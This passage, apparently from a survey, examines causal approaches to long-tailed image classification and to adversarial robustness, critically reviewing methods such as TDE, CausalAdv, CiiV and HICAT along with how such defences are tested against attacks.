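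The TDE subtraction resembles this correction. With one block of features, the subtraction depends on the image only through cos(x, d̂). Both photographs in the earlier example have a cosine of 0.96, so the method subtracts the same amounts from each, and a fixed penalty on "dog" of between 0.024 and 0.36 would also classify both correctly. *Long-tailed Visual Recognition via Gaussian Clouded Logit Adjustment* (2023) groups the two methods together as ways of shifting logits after training. Tang and colleagues conclude that their method should in theory be identical to rebalancing the classifier on fixed features, although they expect it to have practical advantages.

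TDE and logit adjustment also reach similar accuracy. *Class and Attribute-Aware Logit Adjustment for Generalized Long-Tail Learning* (Zhou, Wu and Yang) compares them on the two CIFAR datasets at two levels of imbalance. TDE beats the training version of logit adjustment in three of the four cases, by 0.2 to 2.9 points. Its largest lead is on CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100, where it reached 80.6%. However, Menon and colleagues reached 80.9% there by adjusting the logits after training, using the best value of τ. On ImageNet-LT, their training version reached 51.1% and TDE reached 51.8%, but with different networks.

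The momentum graph therefore adds little to accuracy when class counts are available. TDE could still be useful without them, for example when images arrive in a continuous stream.

Both methods can overcorrect. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) added class-balanced sampling to logit adjustment on CIFAR-100-LT. This raised accuracy on the rarest classes from 26.1% to 31.4%, but lowered it on the most common classes from 62.4% to 48.7% and reduced overall accuracy by 2.2 points.

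### Imbalance within classes

Logit adjustment assumes that P(x | y) is the same in training and testing. Tang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant Feature Learning for Generalized Long-Tailed Classification*, argue that this is unrealistic because the images within a class are also unevenly distributed. Most doves in a dataset may be white, for instance, and most tractors may stand in fields. If z_c stands for the features that define a class and z_a for attributes such as colour or background, then

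P(Y = k | z_c, z_a) = [P(z_c | k) / P(z_c)] × [P(z_a | k, z_c) / P(z_a | z_c)] × P(k).

Logit adjustment corrects only the last factor. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of tractors and harvesters, but 80% of the tractors and only 20% of the harvesters stand in fields. Logit adjustment then changes nothing, although a machine in a field is four times as likely to be a tractor as a harvester. In a test set where half of each stand in fields, the field no longer favors either class.

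Tang, Tao and colleagues call the combined problem of class and attribute imbalance generalised long-tailed classification, and built two benchmarks for it. Few datasets have complete attribute labels, so for ImageNet they used a pretrained model to cluster the images in each class and treated the clusters as attributes. The benchmarks test shifts in class frequency, in attribute frequency, and in both. Nearly all existing long-tailed methods failed to handle the attribute imbalance.

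One method tries to learn features that are invariant across two environments made from the same training data. After some ordinary training, it uses the network's confidence in the true label to estimate how common an image's attributes are. The first environment samples the images of each class evenly, while the second oversamples the 20% with the lowest confidence until they make up 80% of the class. If 10 of 100 tractor images have no field and all 10 are among the 20 with the lowest confidence, the share of images without a field rises from 10% in the first environment to 40% in the second. An extra loss based on invariant risk minimisation then encourages the features of each class to have the same centre in both environments.

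In 2022, Tang and colleagues found that this approach improved every type of long-tailed method they combined it with, including rebalancing, data augmentation and ensembles. But a model may have low confidence on an image because the label is wrong, not because the image has a rare attribute, and oversampling would then give the error more influence. Invariance across the two environments also does little to stop the model from relying on an attribute that is equally common in both.

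Non-causal methods can also address differences in P(x | y) between training and testing. Zhou and colleagues extend logit adjustment with an estimate of this difference, which they obtain from each image's neighbours in feature space. The simpler of their two versions reached 50.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100, compared with 43.9% for ordinary logit adjustment. It also uses artificially mixed training images, which may account for part of the gain.

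### Vision transformers and pretrained models

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks, which build up features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. A vision transformer (ViT) instead divides an image into patches and relates every patch to all the others. *Empowering Vision Transformers with Multi-Scale Causal Intervention for Long-Tailed Image Classification* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that TDE helps much less with a ViT. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT at a ratio of 100, including results for the paper's own method, TSCNet.

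| Network and method | Head classes | Tail classes | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 66.1 | 12.8 | 40.4 |
| ResNet-50 with TDE | 64.4 | 20.2 | 45.0 |
| ViT | 92.9 | 61.3 | 79.5 |
| ViT with TDE | 93.7 | 62.4 | 80.3 |
| ViT with TSCNet | 93.2 | 77.8 | 86.0 |

The ViT still scored more than 30 points lower on tail classes than on head classes, so it had plenty of room to improve. Yan and colleagues suggest that TDE can't correct the ViT's remaining errors, many of which are confusions between similar classes.

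TSCNet treats the background and the uneven class distribution as confounders. Its first stage cuts the main object out of each training image and stores the remaining background. It then adds random pieces of these backgrounds to other training images, so that a background no longer indicates a particular class. The second stage takes a balanced set of images, alters their style by mixing in part of another image's frequency spectrum, and trains on the results.

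Most of the improvement on tail classes comes from the second stage. At a ratio of 50, the first stage raised the ViT's tail accuracy from 71.2% to 74.8%, and the second raised it to 81.9%. Yan and colleagues also tested whether the content of the stored backgrounds matters. Using background features in one part of the first stage raised overall accuracy by 1.1 points, while using random features raised it by 0.4 points. This is some evidence for the causal explanation, but the effect is small, and tail accuracy rose by only 0.1 points.

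Pretrained models have a further imbalance, because their pretraining data are long-tailed too. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Bias of Foundation Model under Long-tailed Distribution*, fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet-LT. They had no access to its pretraining data, so they estimated from its predictions how common each class had been. After logit adjustment for the fine-tuning data, accuracy was 88.1% on the classes with the highest estimates and 65.3% on those with the lowest. Also adjusting for the estimated pretraining frequencies during training left both figures almost unchanged. Some classes in the lower group may also be harder to recognise for other reasons.

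Chen and colleagues propose that the confounder is an incomplete set of features. For example, one pretrained model may recognise a dog mainly by its head, and another by its body. For their backdoor adjustment, they fine-tune CLIP and two similar models, OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP, with logit adjustment and average the predictions with equal weights. On ImageNet-LT, the averaged predictions reached 79.6%, compared with 77.0% for LIFT, a method from *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) that fine-tunes a single model with a logit-adjusted loss.

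This adjustment is an ensemble of three models. If it worked by removing a confounder from pretraining, it should help most with the classes that were rare in pretraining. On the scene dataset Places365-LT, it improved accuracy on those classes by 1.3 to 1.5 points over logit adjustment, about the same as its overall gain of 1.5 points over LIFT.

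## Does causal structure explain adversarial vulnerability?

An image classifier can be highly accurate on new photographs and still misclassify almost all of them after changes too small to see. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trace this weakness to patterns that do predict the label.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f of the image, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of 1 or −1, a feature is useful if E[y f(x)] > 0. It is robustly useful if E[min over allowed δ of y f(x + δ)] > 0, meaning that it still predicts the label after the worst allowed change. An attacker can remove or reverse the correlation between a useful but non-robust feature and the label. Ordinary training selects features only for usefulness, so a network learns both robust and non-robust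 ones.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. For each image in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, they chose a target class, altered the image slightly until a trained network assigned it to that class, and labelled it with that class. A picture that looks like a dog might therefore be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels. They did the same with Restricted ImageNet, which groups part of ImageNet into a few broad classes.

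| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the new network in the last row was right 43.7% of the time, even though the visible shapes in its training set had the wrong labels. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that learns the visible shape of a dog will call real dogs cats. The invisible alterations must therefore have contained information about real cats.

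The same features could explain why an attack computed for one network often fools another. Among five network designs, those that learned most from the relabelled images were also fooled most often by attacks on the original network. Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that every adversarial example works this way. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer between networks and don't teach a new network anything useful.

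Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question how informative non-robust features are. They trained networks on images containing only robust or only non-robust features, and compared each with a network trained by the same method on natural images. On Tiny-ImageNet, networks trained with labels retained 88.0% of the natural-image network's accuracy when trained on robust features and 64.5% when trained on non-robust ones. With contrastive learning, which uses no labels and teaches a network to represent altered copies of an image similarly, the figures were 77.5% for robust features and 7.4% for non-robust ones. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. However, they had extracted the features from networks trained with labels, which may favour that kind of training.

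Spurious and non-robust features are defined differently, although the survey *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* (2024) treats the two terms as synonyms. A feature is spurious if it stops predicting the label in some environment of interest, and non-robust if it stops predicting the label when someone alters the input. In the relabelling experiment, the non-robust features predicted the labels of ordinary test images, so a causal explanation of attacks has to show why such features should count as spurious.

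### Two causal graphs of an attack

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *CausalAdv*, divide the causes of an image X into its content C and its style S, which are independent of each other. Only content affects the label Y, so the graph contains C → X ← S and C → Y. An attacker adds a perturbation E, whose direct causes are the image, the label and the parameters θ of the network under attack:

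E := M(X, Y, θ, U_E).

The noise term U_E covers details such as the random starting point of an attacker's search. The hard intervention do(E = 0) gives natural images. An attack is a soft intervention, which replaces M with a function that searches for the most damaging perturbation.

In this graph the image is a collider, so conditioning on it can connect style to content and, through content, to the label. Zhang and colleagues argue that networks learn this connection instead of relying on content alone. They write

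P(Y | X) = Σ_s P(s | X) P(Y | X, s),

and a matching formula for attacked images. An imperceptible perturbation can hardly change the style, they reason, so the attack must work mainly by changing P(Y | X, s), the relation between style and label.

Tang, Tao and Zhang (2021), in *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention*, use a confounder instead of a collider. An unobserved pattern, here called H, affects both the image and Y, so the graph has X ← H → Y as well as X → Y. For example, images of the digit 1 contain many vertical edges. A network may count vertical edges without learning the overall shape, and an attacker can add faint edges much more easily than redraw the digit. In their account, an attack towards a wrong label ŷ increases the difference

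P(Y = ŷ | X = x + δ) − P(Y = ŷ | do(X = x + δ)),

while the second term stays where it was before the attack.

*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) applies the same graph to text. If professional film critics use more jargon and give lower ratings, a model may learn to treat jargon as a sign of a negative review. An attacker can then make the model misclassify a favourable review by replacing ordinary words with jargon.

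In the first graph, style and label are independent until one knows the image, whereas in the second, the pattern and the label correlate across the whole dataset. The second graph fits the relabelling experiment better, because a useful feature by definition correlates with the label across the whole dataset. In the first graph, a feature that depended only on style would have E[y f(x)] = 0 and so would not be useful. A feature that mixed style and content could be useful, but its correlation with the label would come from the content. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless cite the relabelling experiment as consistent with their account.

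### The true label or the network's output?

The second graph has a different problem. Tang and colleagues define Y as the prediction, but a trained network computes its prediction from the pixels alone, so a pattern can affect the prediction only through the image. Without the arrow H → Y there is no confounding, and P(Y | X = x) equals P(Y | do(X = x)). The difference that the attacker is supposed to increase is therefore always zero. The second term also can't stay fixed, because setting the pixels to new values changes the prediction, which is the purpose of the attack.

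If Y is instead the true label, the second term stays fixed, because adding faint edges to a finished image doesn't change which digit the writer meant. But P(Y | X) then describes the data, not the network. The edges are also a poor example of a common cause, since writing a 1 produces them. A real confounder would be something like the writer's identity, if one writer used a thick pen and mostly wrote 1s.

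Tang and colleagues illustrate their theory with an artificial dataset in which geometric shapes determine the category and blocks of colour only correlate with it. Attacks on an ordinary network mainly altered the colour blocks. This shows that attacks exploit a confounded pattern when a dataset has a strong one. But the experimenters put the pattern there, so the result can't show how much confounding contributes to the vulnerability of networks trained on photographs.

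### Does the image link style to label?

In the first graph, Y is the true label, and the link between style and label depends on the image being ambiguous. Suppose content and style are each 0 or 1, content is the label, and the image records only their sum. If the sum is 1, learning that the style is 0 reveals that the content is 1. Now suppose the image records both values separately. The content is then known from the image, and the style adds nothing. In general,

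P(Y | X, S) = P(Y | X) if X fully determines C.

Conditioning on the image still opens the collider, but it also fixes the content, which blocks the rest of the path.

Adversarial examples are much closer to the second case, because a viewer can still see what the picture shows. Style could help with photographs that are too blurred or dark to recognize, but attacks don't depend on those. In Tang and colleagues' tests, the strongest attack reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.4% to zero. A network trained on limited data could still rely on style by mistake, but the explanation would then be the limited data or the training method, not a link between style and label in the graph.

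### Vulnerability without confounding

A simple example, adapted from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, has neither a confounder nor a style variable. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability and causes 100 features:

x_i = 0.2y + N_i, for i = 1, …, 100.

The noise terms are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The sign of a single feature matches the label only 57.9% of the time. The average of all 100 features has mean 0.2y and standard deviation 0.1, so its sign matches the label with probability Φ(0.2/0.1), or 97.7%, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. No classifier based on these features is more accurate.

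An attacker now shifts every feature by 0.4, less than half a standard deviation, towards the other class. The mean of the average becomes −0.2y, and accuracy falls to 2.3%. If each feature instead moved by 0.4 in a random direction, most of the changes would cancel and accuracy would be 96.8%.

Tsipras and colleagues also include a strong feature that equals y in 95% of cases and −y in the rest. A shift of 0.4 can't change its sign. The table compares classifiers that use the weak features, the strong one, or the most accurate combination of both.

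| Classifier | No attack | Weak features shifted by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% |
| Most accurate combination | 99.2% | 9.8% |

"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" (Tsipras et al., 2019) proves that accuracy and adversarial robustness unavoidably conflict in a synthetic task where one feature matches the label 95% of the time and many others are each weakly correlated with it. Any classifier with accuracy 1 − δ on unperturbed inputs has at most 19δ accuracy under attack, so one that is right 99% of the time can't exceed 19%. Because this bound holds for every classifier, more training data would not help.

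All 101 features are effects of the label, and their mechanisms can all be the same in every hospital, country or year, so the causal graph gives no reason to prefer the strong feature to the weak ones. A feature's vulnerability depends on how far apart the two classes are along it, compared with how far an attacker may move it. Ilyas and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by analyzing two normal distributions, where vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the distances that separate the classes and the norm that limits the attacker.

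The causal account would become circular if its defenders counted the attack itself as an environment. The weak features would then be spurious, because their relation to the label reverses under attack, but "spurious" would mean only that an attacker can change the feature, which is what the account was supposed to explain. Tang and colleagues likewise consider Ilyas and colleagues' notion of non-robust features circular, because identifying those features requires adversarial examples.

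### Does the causal direction matter?

A better reply is that the example is anticausal, since the classifier infers a cause from its effects. In *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018) argue that attacks should be expected in anticausal tasks. A simple, smooth mechanism can have a complicated inverse, so a tiny change in the effect may correspond to a large change in the inferred cause. They knew of only one published attack outside anticausal prediction, on a generative autoencoder, and they argue that it exploited the encoder, the part that infers causes. The lack of other attacks is weak evidence for their argument, because they also say that most machine-learning tasks are anticausal, which left attackers few other targets.

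*Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) hypothesizes that adversarial examples should be impossible, or at least harder to find, when a model predicts effects from causes. In their 2021 review, Schölkopf and colleagues claim only that they should be harder to find. The reasoning is that the function from causes to effects is a mechanism, which holds under every permitted intervention. Their example is a bank that scores loan applicants. Moving to a richer neighbourhood may raise an applicant's score without making them more likely to repay, whereas paying off a debt probably does make them more likely to repay, so a higher score is correct.

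This protection holds only if the applicant changes the cause itself. An applicant who forges a bank statement lowers the recorded debt but not the real debt, and a model that uses only causes will be wrong. An attack on pixels is similar because it changes the image but not the scene. The worst-case theorem for causal predictors doesn't cover such attacks, because it assumes that P(Y | causes) stays the same, and forged records change the relation between the recorded causes and the outcome.

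The learned function may also approximate the mechanism poorly, and Schölkopf and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that attacks could exploit this. In the earlier example of an image scored by a weighted sum, tiny changes to many pixels added up to a large change in the score. An attacker can use such changes to turn small errors in the learned weights into a large error in the score, whether the pixels are causes or effects of the label.

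Their own discussion of handwritten digits suggests a further objection. As with the tumour images, the direction of the arrow depends on where the labels come from. A writer might draw digits from a list of labels, choose the digits and record the labels alongside them, or label finished images. Schölkopf and colleagues note that different causal models like these can produce the same statistical model. Ordinary training would then produce the same network, with the same weaknesses, in all three cases, so the direction of the arrow can't be what makes that network vulnerable.

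Kilbertus and colleagues propose searching through possible causes instead of inferring them directly from an image, which is difficult. If a program has an exact model of how causes produce images, and there are finitely many causes, it can try each one until it reproduces the input. To recognise a cat, for instance, it could render a library of objects from every angle. They prove that this procedure "cannot be fooled", because a teapot never renders as a cat. But changing a single pixel may leave the program without an exact match, which would let an attacker prevent it from answering without causing a wrong answer. If the program accepts approximate matches, someone has to decide which differences matter, and the proof no longer applies.

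Schölkopf and colleagues support the causal approach by citing image classifiers that model how labels produce images. Such a model isn't enough in the example with 101 features. Applying Bayes' rule to the exact causal model gives the most accurate combination in the table, but its accuracy still falls to 9.8%.

### An indirect test

None of these works directly tests the explanation by comparing attacks on causal and anticausal tasks with similar inputs, similar accuracy and the same kind of network. In the nearest experiment, *Measuring the Effect of Causal Disentanglement on the Adversarial Robustness*, Ness, Marijan and Bose (2023) tested whether networks that separate causal from confounding information are harder to attack. They trained four networks designed for this separation on three image datasets. They measured separation as 1 minus the distance correlation between the two internal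 signals, so 1 means the signals are independent. Across the 12 combinations of network and dataset, the correlation between separation and robustness was 0.820 (p = 0.001).

The correlation is strong, but the networks differed in other ways. The two with the highest average accuracy under attack, CausalAdv and DICE, were both trained on adversarial examples. CaaM, which was not, had the lowest separation, at 0.13, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 83.6% to 4.5% under attack.

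The fourth network, CAMA, provides the best evidence for the causal account. It had the highest separation, 0.92, and was trained on slightly moved images but not on attacks. On handwritten digits, its accuracy was 95.6% without an attack and 81.8% under attack. However, its architecture differed from that of the other three, and on CIFAR-10 it was only 35.1% accurate before the attack. The 12 results also aren't independent, because they come from four networks, so the p-value overstates the evidence. Finally, two signals can be independent without either containing the causes of the label.

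### Explanations inside the network

Both causal graphs model how images and labels arise, but the source of vulnerability could also lie in how a network stores information. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) studies superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then have to overlap, so activating one also slightly activates others. An attacker can therefore change one target feature a lot by activating many others a little.

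In experiments with small networks that compressed 100 inputs into 20 hidden units and then reconstructed them, more superposition generally made the networks easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. The task has no label for a spurious feature to correlate with. Small effects still add up, as in the example with 100 weak features. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) also finds that superposition is enough to create vulnerability in synthetic settings.

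The evidence from real image classifiers is less direct. Gorton and Lewis found signs of less superposition in adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks, but they could not change superposition in such a network and observe the effect on attacks. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) offers another explanation, attributing adversarial examples to the high dimension of the sets of inputs that a network treats as the same concept. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that no explanation is widely accepted.

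### How an attack differs from a natural shift

The arrow θ → E in Zhang and colleagues' graph shows that an attack depends on the model. Retraining a classifier therefore changes the attack, but it does not change the images from a hospital's new scanner.

Methods such as invariant risk minimisation learn by comparing environments in existing datasets. This limits what they can learn about adversarial attacks, because those datasets can't include attacks on the model that training will produce. Adversarial training avoids this problem by generating attacks on the current model in every round.

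An attack can depend less on the model. Zhang and colleagues note that removing θ from the causes of E gives a black-box attack, made without access to the network's parameters. Removing X gives a universal attack, which adds the same perturbation to every image. A universal perturbation printed on a transparent film over a camera lens would act much like a new scanner. A defender could treat photographs taken through the film as another environment and retrain the model on them, but the attacker could then print a new film for the retrained model.

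## Do defences derived from causal models withstand attack?

A defence fails if an attacker can find a permitted change that fools it, but researchers can only report the attacks they tried. The accuracy they measure under attack is therefore an upper limit, which a better attack may lower. This matters for causal defences because some involve randomness, which can make an attack fail without making the network more robust.

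### How to test a defence

A defence that rounds every pixel value before classifying an image can look secure because rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so an attacker cannot use the gradient to find adversarial examples. The adversarial examples still exist, and the attacker can find them by using the gradient of the same network without the rounding, or by trying random changes and keeping those that raise the loss. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found problems of this kind in seven of the nine defences they examined, and broke six of those completely and one partly.

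AutoAttack, the standard test, combines four attacks. Two follow the gradient of different loss functions and adjust their step sizes automatically. The third searches for the smallest change that moves an image across the boundary between classes, and the fourth uses only the network's outputs. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. The user sets only the size of the permitted change, so a badly tuned attack is less likely to make the defence look stronger than it is.

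A fixed set of attacks can still miss a particular defence's weakness. An adaptive attack takes account of every part of the defence, including any image processing and any additional loss, but it is easy to design badly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks.

An attack on a random defence should also average the gradient over many runs. If the defence adds noise to the image, the gradient from a single run is partly noise too. Suppose the true gradient for a pixel is 1 and the noise in it has a standard deviation of 5. One run gives the right sign only 58% of the time, but the average of 100 runs gives it 98% of the time. AutoAttack has a separate version for random defences that does this averaging.

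### Adding a style term to adversarial training

CausalAdv, the defence that Zhang and colleagues derive from their graph of content and style, minimises the average of

loss(h(X + E), Y) + γ loss(h(X), Y) + λ [loss(g(s(X + E)), Y) + β loss(g(s(X)), Y)].

Here E is an attack on the current network, h is the main classifier, s(X) is a representation of style, and g is a second classifier that predicts the label from s(X). The first term is the loss on attacked images and the second is the loss on unaltered ones. The terms in square brackets are the losses of g on both kinds of image.

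If γ and λ are both 0, only the first term remains, which is standard adversarial training. If only λ is 0, and the label in the first term is replaced with the network's own prediction for the unaltered image, the result is TRADES, a well-known variant that trains the network to make similar predictions for an image and its attacked copy. Everything specific to the causal graph is therefore in the square brackets.

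Photographs don't come with style labels, so Zhang and colleagues construct style from the network. They treat the output layer's scores as content. For style, they take the directions of the network's internal representation that are uncorrelated with those scores, and add Gaussian noise. A ResNet-18 represents an image with 512 numbers, and scoring ten classes requires at most ten directions, so "style" covers nearly everything that the output layer ignores.

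The style terms are meant to make the relation between style and label the same for natural and attacked images. But they do this by rewarding g for predicting the label correctly in both cases, which trains the supposed style to carry information about the label, even though style has no effect on the label in the causal graph. In practice, the method resembles attaching a second classifier to the network and training both on attacked images. Giving the second classifier a random set of directions would show whether the division into content and style matters.

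The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 for WRN-34-10, a large convolutional network, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value.

| Training | Unaltered images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 86.63 | 49.58 |
| Standard, with style terms | 85.24 | 51.56 |
| TRADES | 84.32 | 52.46 |
| TRADES, with style terms | 84.19 | 54.09 |

The style terms raise accuracy under attack by 1.98 points for standard adversarial training and 1.63 points for TRADES, but lower accuracy on unaltered images by 1.39 and 0.13 points, respectively. Switching from standard adversarial training to TRADES, which doesn't require a causal graph, raises accuracy under attack by 2.88 points.

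The gains from TRADES and the style terms also overlap. Against a 20-step gradient attack on a ResNet-18, accuracy was 51.92% with standard training, 53.64% with TRADES, and 54.44% with standard training plus the style terms. Combining TRADES with the style terms gave 54.55%, hardly more than the style terms alone. The style terms also reduced overfitting to the training attacks. Under standard training, accuracy against this attack fell from 51.92% at its best to 46.38% at the end of training, compared with a fall from 54.44% to 51.82% when the style terms were added. A good regulariser would be expected to have this effect whether or not it removes a spurious correlation.

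Zhang and colleagues checked for obfuscated gradients, and the improvement seems genuine. Accuracy was 51.82% under the ordinary 20-step attack and 51.68% when they added the style terms to the attacker's objective. The ordinary attack was not at full strength, since running it for 100 steps lowered accuracy to 48.05%, but there was also a gain under AutoAttack, which is a stronger test.

### Random masks as an instrumental variable

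Tang and colleagues propose a defence, CiiV, that does not need adversarial training. They start from a linear model in which c is a hidden confounder and r is an instrument:

x = w_c c + w_r r + b

y = w x + v c

If the instrument takes two values r_i and r_j while c stays the same, subtraction removes the confounder:

y_i − y_j = w(x_i − x_j).

For example, if w = 2, v = 3 and c = 1, changing x from 1 to 4 changes y from 5 to 11. The ratio of the differences is 6/3 = 2, the correct effect.

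In CiiV the instrument is a random mask that keeps most pixels near a chosen centre and fewer farther away, loosely imitating the retina. Tang and colleagues assume that the contribution of causal features is proportional to α, the share of pixels that the mask keeps, whereas the contribution of confounding patterns is not. If F(x_i) stands for the network's features under mask i, the additional loss is

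Σ over pairs of masks ‖α_j F(x_i) − α_i F(x_j)‖.

With one mask that keeps 90% of the pixels and another that keeps 80%, a contribution proportional to α cancels, because 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0. A constant confounding contribution c leaves (0.8 − 0.9)c = −0.1c, which the loss penalises.

The mask is random, so it is independent of any confounder in the image, and it affects the network's output only through the image. If Y is the output, the mask therefore meets the formal conditions for an instrument. But there is then no confounding to remove, as with the graph behind this defence, so an instrument is not useful. If Y is the true label, masking a finished photograph leaves Y unchanged, so y_i − y_j is zero and the estimated effect is zero too.

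The defence therefore depends on the coverage assumption, which can fail. In the earlier example with 100 weak features, a small shift in every feature reversed the classifier's answer. A mask that keeps half of those features halves their sum on average. The sum is therefore proportional to coverage, as a causal contribution is supposed to be, so the CiiV loss would not remove it. Tang and colleagues acknowledge a different limit. Their assumption covers only fragile local patterns, so the method would not stop a network from using a keyboard as evidence of a monitor.

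The table gives their percentage accuracy under AutoAttack, with a ResNet-18 and changes of up to 8/255. Randomised smoothing, which also uses no adversarial training, classifies many noisy copies of an image and combines the predictions.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | mini-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Randomised smoothing | 40.10 | 18.50 | 6.93 |
| CiiV | 43.23 | 23.05 | 8.73 |
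| Adversarial training | 43.18 | 20.04 | 13.52 |
| CiiV with adversarial training | 54.21 | 32.01 | 19.30 |

If its reported results are taken at face value, CiiV matches adversarial training on CIFAR-10 without training on attacked images. But besides the masks, it adds random changes in brightness of up to 0.9, while the attacker may change a pixel value by only about 0.03. It averages three random draws each time it processes an image. Increasing the number of draws from one to five lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 57.25% to 37.87% and raised accuracy on unaltered images from 82.44% to 88.29%.

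Tang and colleagues suggest that fewer draws suppress more confounding patterns. But fewer draws also give the attacker a noisier gradient, which would produce the same trend without any gain in security. They ran some sensible checks. Accuracy fell to zero when a strong attack could change the image freely, longer attacks stopped making progress after about 100 steps, and attacks without gradients were weaker. None of these checks averaged the gradient over many draws, so the 43.23% may be much too high. The figure for randomised smoothing, which used ten draws, has the same problem. An outside team could settle this by repeating the test with an averaged attack.

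Even in these results, the causal loss accounts for the smaller part of the gain. On CIFAR-100, random masking and brightness changes without the loss raised accuracy under AutoAttack from zero to 18.32%, and adding the loss raised it to 23.05%.

### Correcting the features of attacked images

An instrument can also come from the attack itself. Kim, Lee and Ro (2023), in *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network*, start with an adversarially trained network and define

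Z = F(attacked image) − F(natural image),

where F is the output of the last convolutional layer. Z is the instrument and F(attacked image) is the treatment. One small network learns to correct the change in features so that the classifier gives the right label, while an opposing network produces changes that make this as hard as possible. Kim and colleagues call the corrected features causal.

The correction needs both the natural image and its attacked copy, which a deployed system doesn't have, so the researchers use it only in training. For each image, they search for a tiny change to the pixels that reproduces the corrected features. They then penalise the network if its predictions for the attacked image and the version with this change differ.

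Z does not look like a valid instrument. The attacker computes the attack from the image, the label and the network, so any hidden pattern in the image can influence Z. Kim and colleagues argue that Z has no direct connection with the outcome because the classifier's accuracy is 0.0% when it receives Z alone. But with ten classes, an input unrelated to the label would give an accuracy of about 10%. Accuracy this far below chance means that Z carries information about the label.

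The results of the training method are stronger than this argument for it. The method raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.6 to 3.9 percentage points in all 45 combinations of five forms of adversarial training, three networks and three datasets. On CIFAR-10 with WRN-34-10, accuracy rose from 45.6% to 49.5% with standard adversarial training, but only from 50.3% to 51.3% with the strongest of the five forms. The helpful images could explain these gains without an instrument, since they give the network an easier target than a label alone.

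Other defences already use helpful images, which researchers create by running an attack in reverse, so that the network becomes more confident in the true label. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, found that the added confidence often comes from the background. Removing all backgrounds is a poor remedy, because snow, for example, is useful evidence of a snowplow. Their method, HICAT, subtracts an adjustable part of the background's contribution from the network's scores:

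z* = z − w z_B, with w = (1 − b)/2.

z contains the scores for the helpful image, z_B contains the scores for its background alone, and b is an estimate of whether the background helps (1) or misleads (−1). Training brings the scores for the attacked image closer to z*, and a further term separates the scores for object and background.

Luo and colleagues calculate b from the probability of the true label given the whole image, p, and given the background alone, p′. They divide p − p′ by its absolute value plus a tiny constant, so b is almost always close to 1 or −1. If a cow on grass has p = 0.9 and the grass alone has p′ = 0.6, b is about 1 and the method leaves the grass in place. But grass that accounts for so much of the confidence may well be a spurious cue. That depends on how often cows stand on grass elsewhere, which can't be determined from one image. A second network learns to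 predict b, and its predictions can be less extreme, but they don't add the missing information.

On CIFAR-10 with a WRN-28-10, HICAT reached 54.56% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 53.10% for an earlier method that always subtracts the whole background and 52.17% for one that uses the helpful images unchanged. With fixed weights, HICAT reached 52.99%, so adjusting the weights for each image added about 1.6 points. HICAT also had the highest accuracy of the eight methods on unaltered images, at 85.92%. The estimate of b evidently helps, although it does not measure the quantity it is named after.

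### Defences with a guarantee

A certified defence comes with a proof that no permitted change can alter its prediction for a given input. Randomised smoothing gives such proofs for changes of limited Euclidean length. If the network assigns noisy copies of the input to class A with probability p_A, and to the next most likely class with probability p_B, the prediction can't change within a radius of

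R = (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.32. In practice, a program estimates the probabilities from thousands of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high confidence, typically 99.9%.

*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* interprets smoothing as a backdoor adjustment, because both average predictions over another variable. The resemblance is only formal, since a backdoor adjustment averages over a confounder, such as a reviewer's taste, while smoothing averages over randomly generated noise that has no connection with the rating. The proof of the certified radius also does not use a causal graph.

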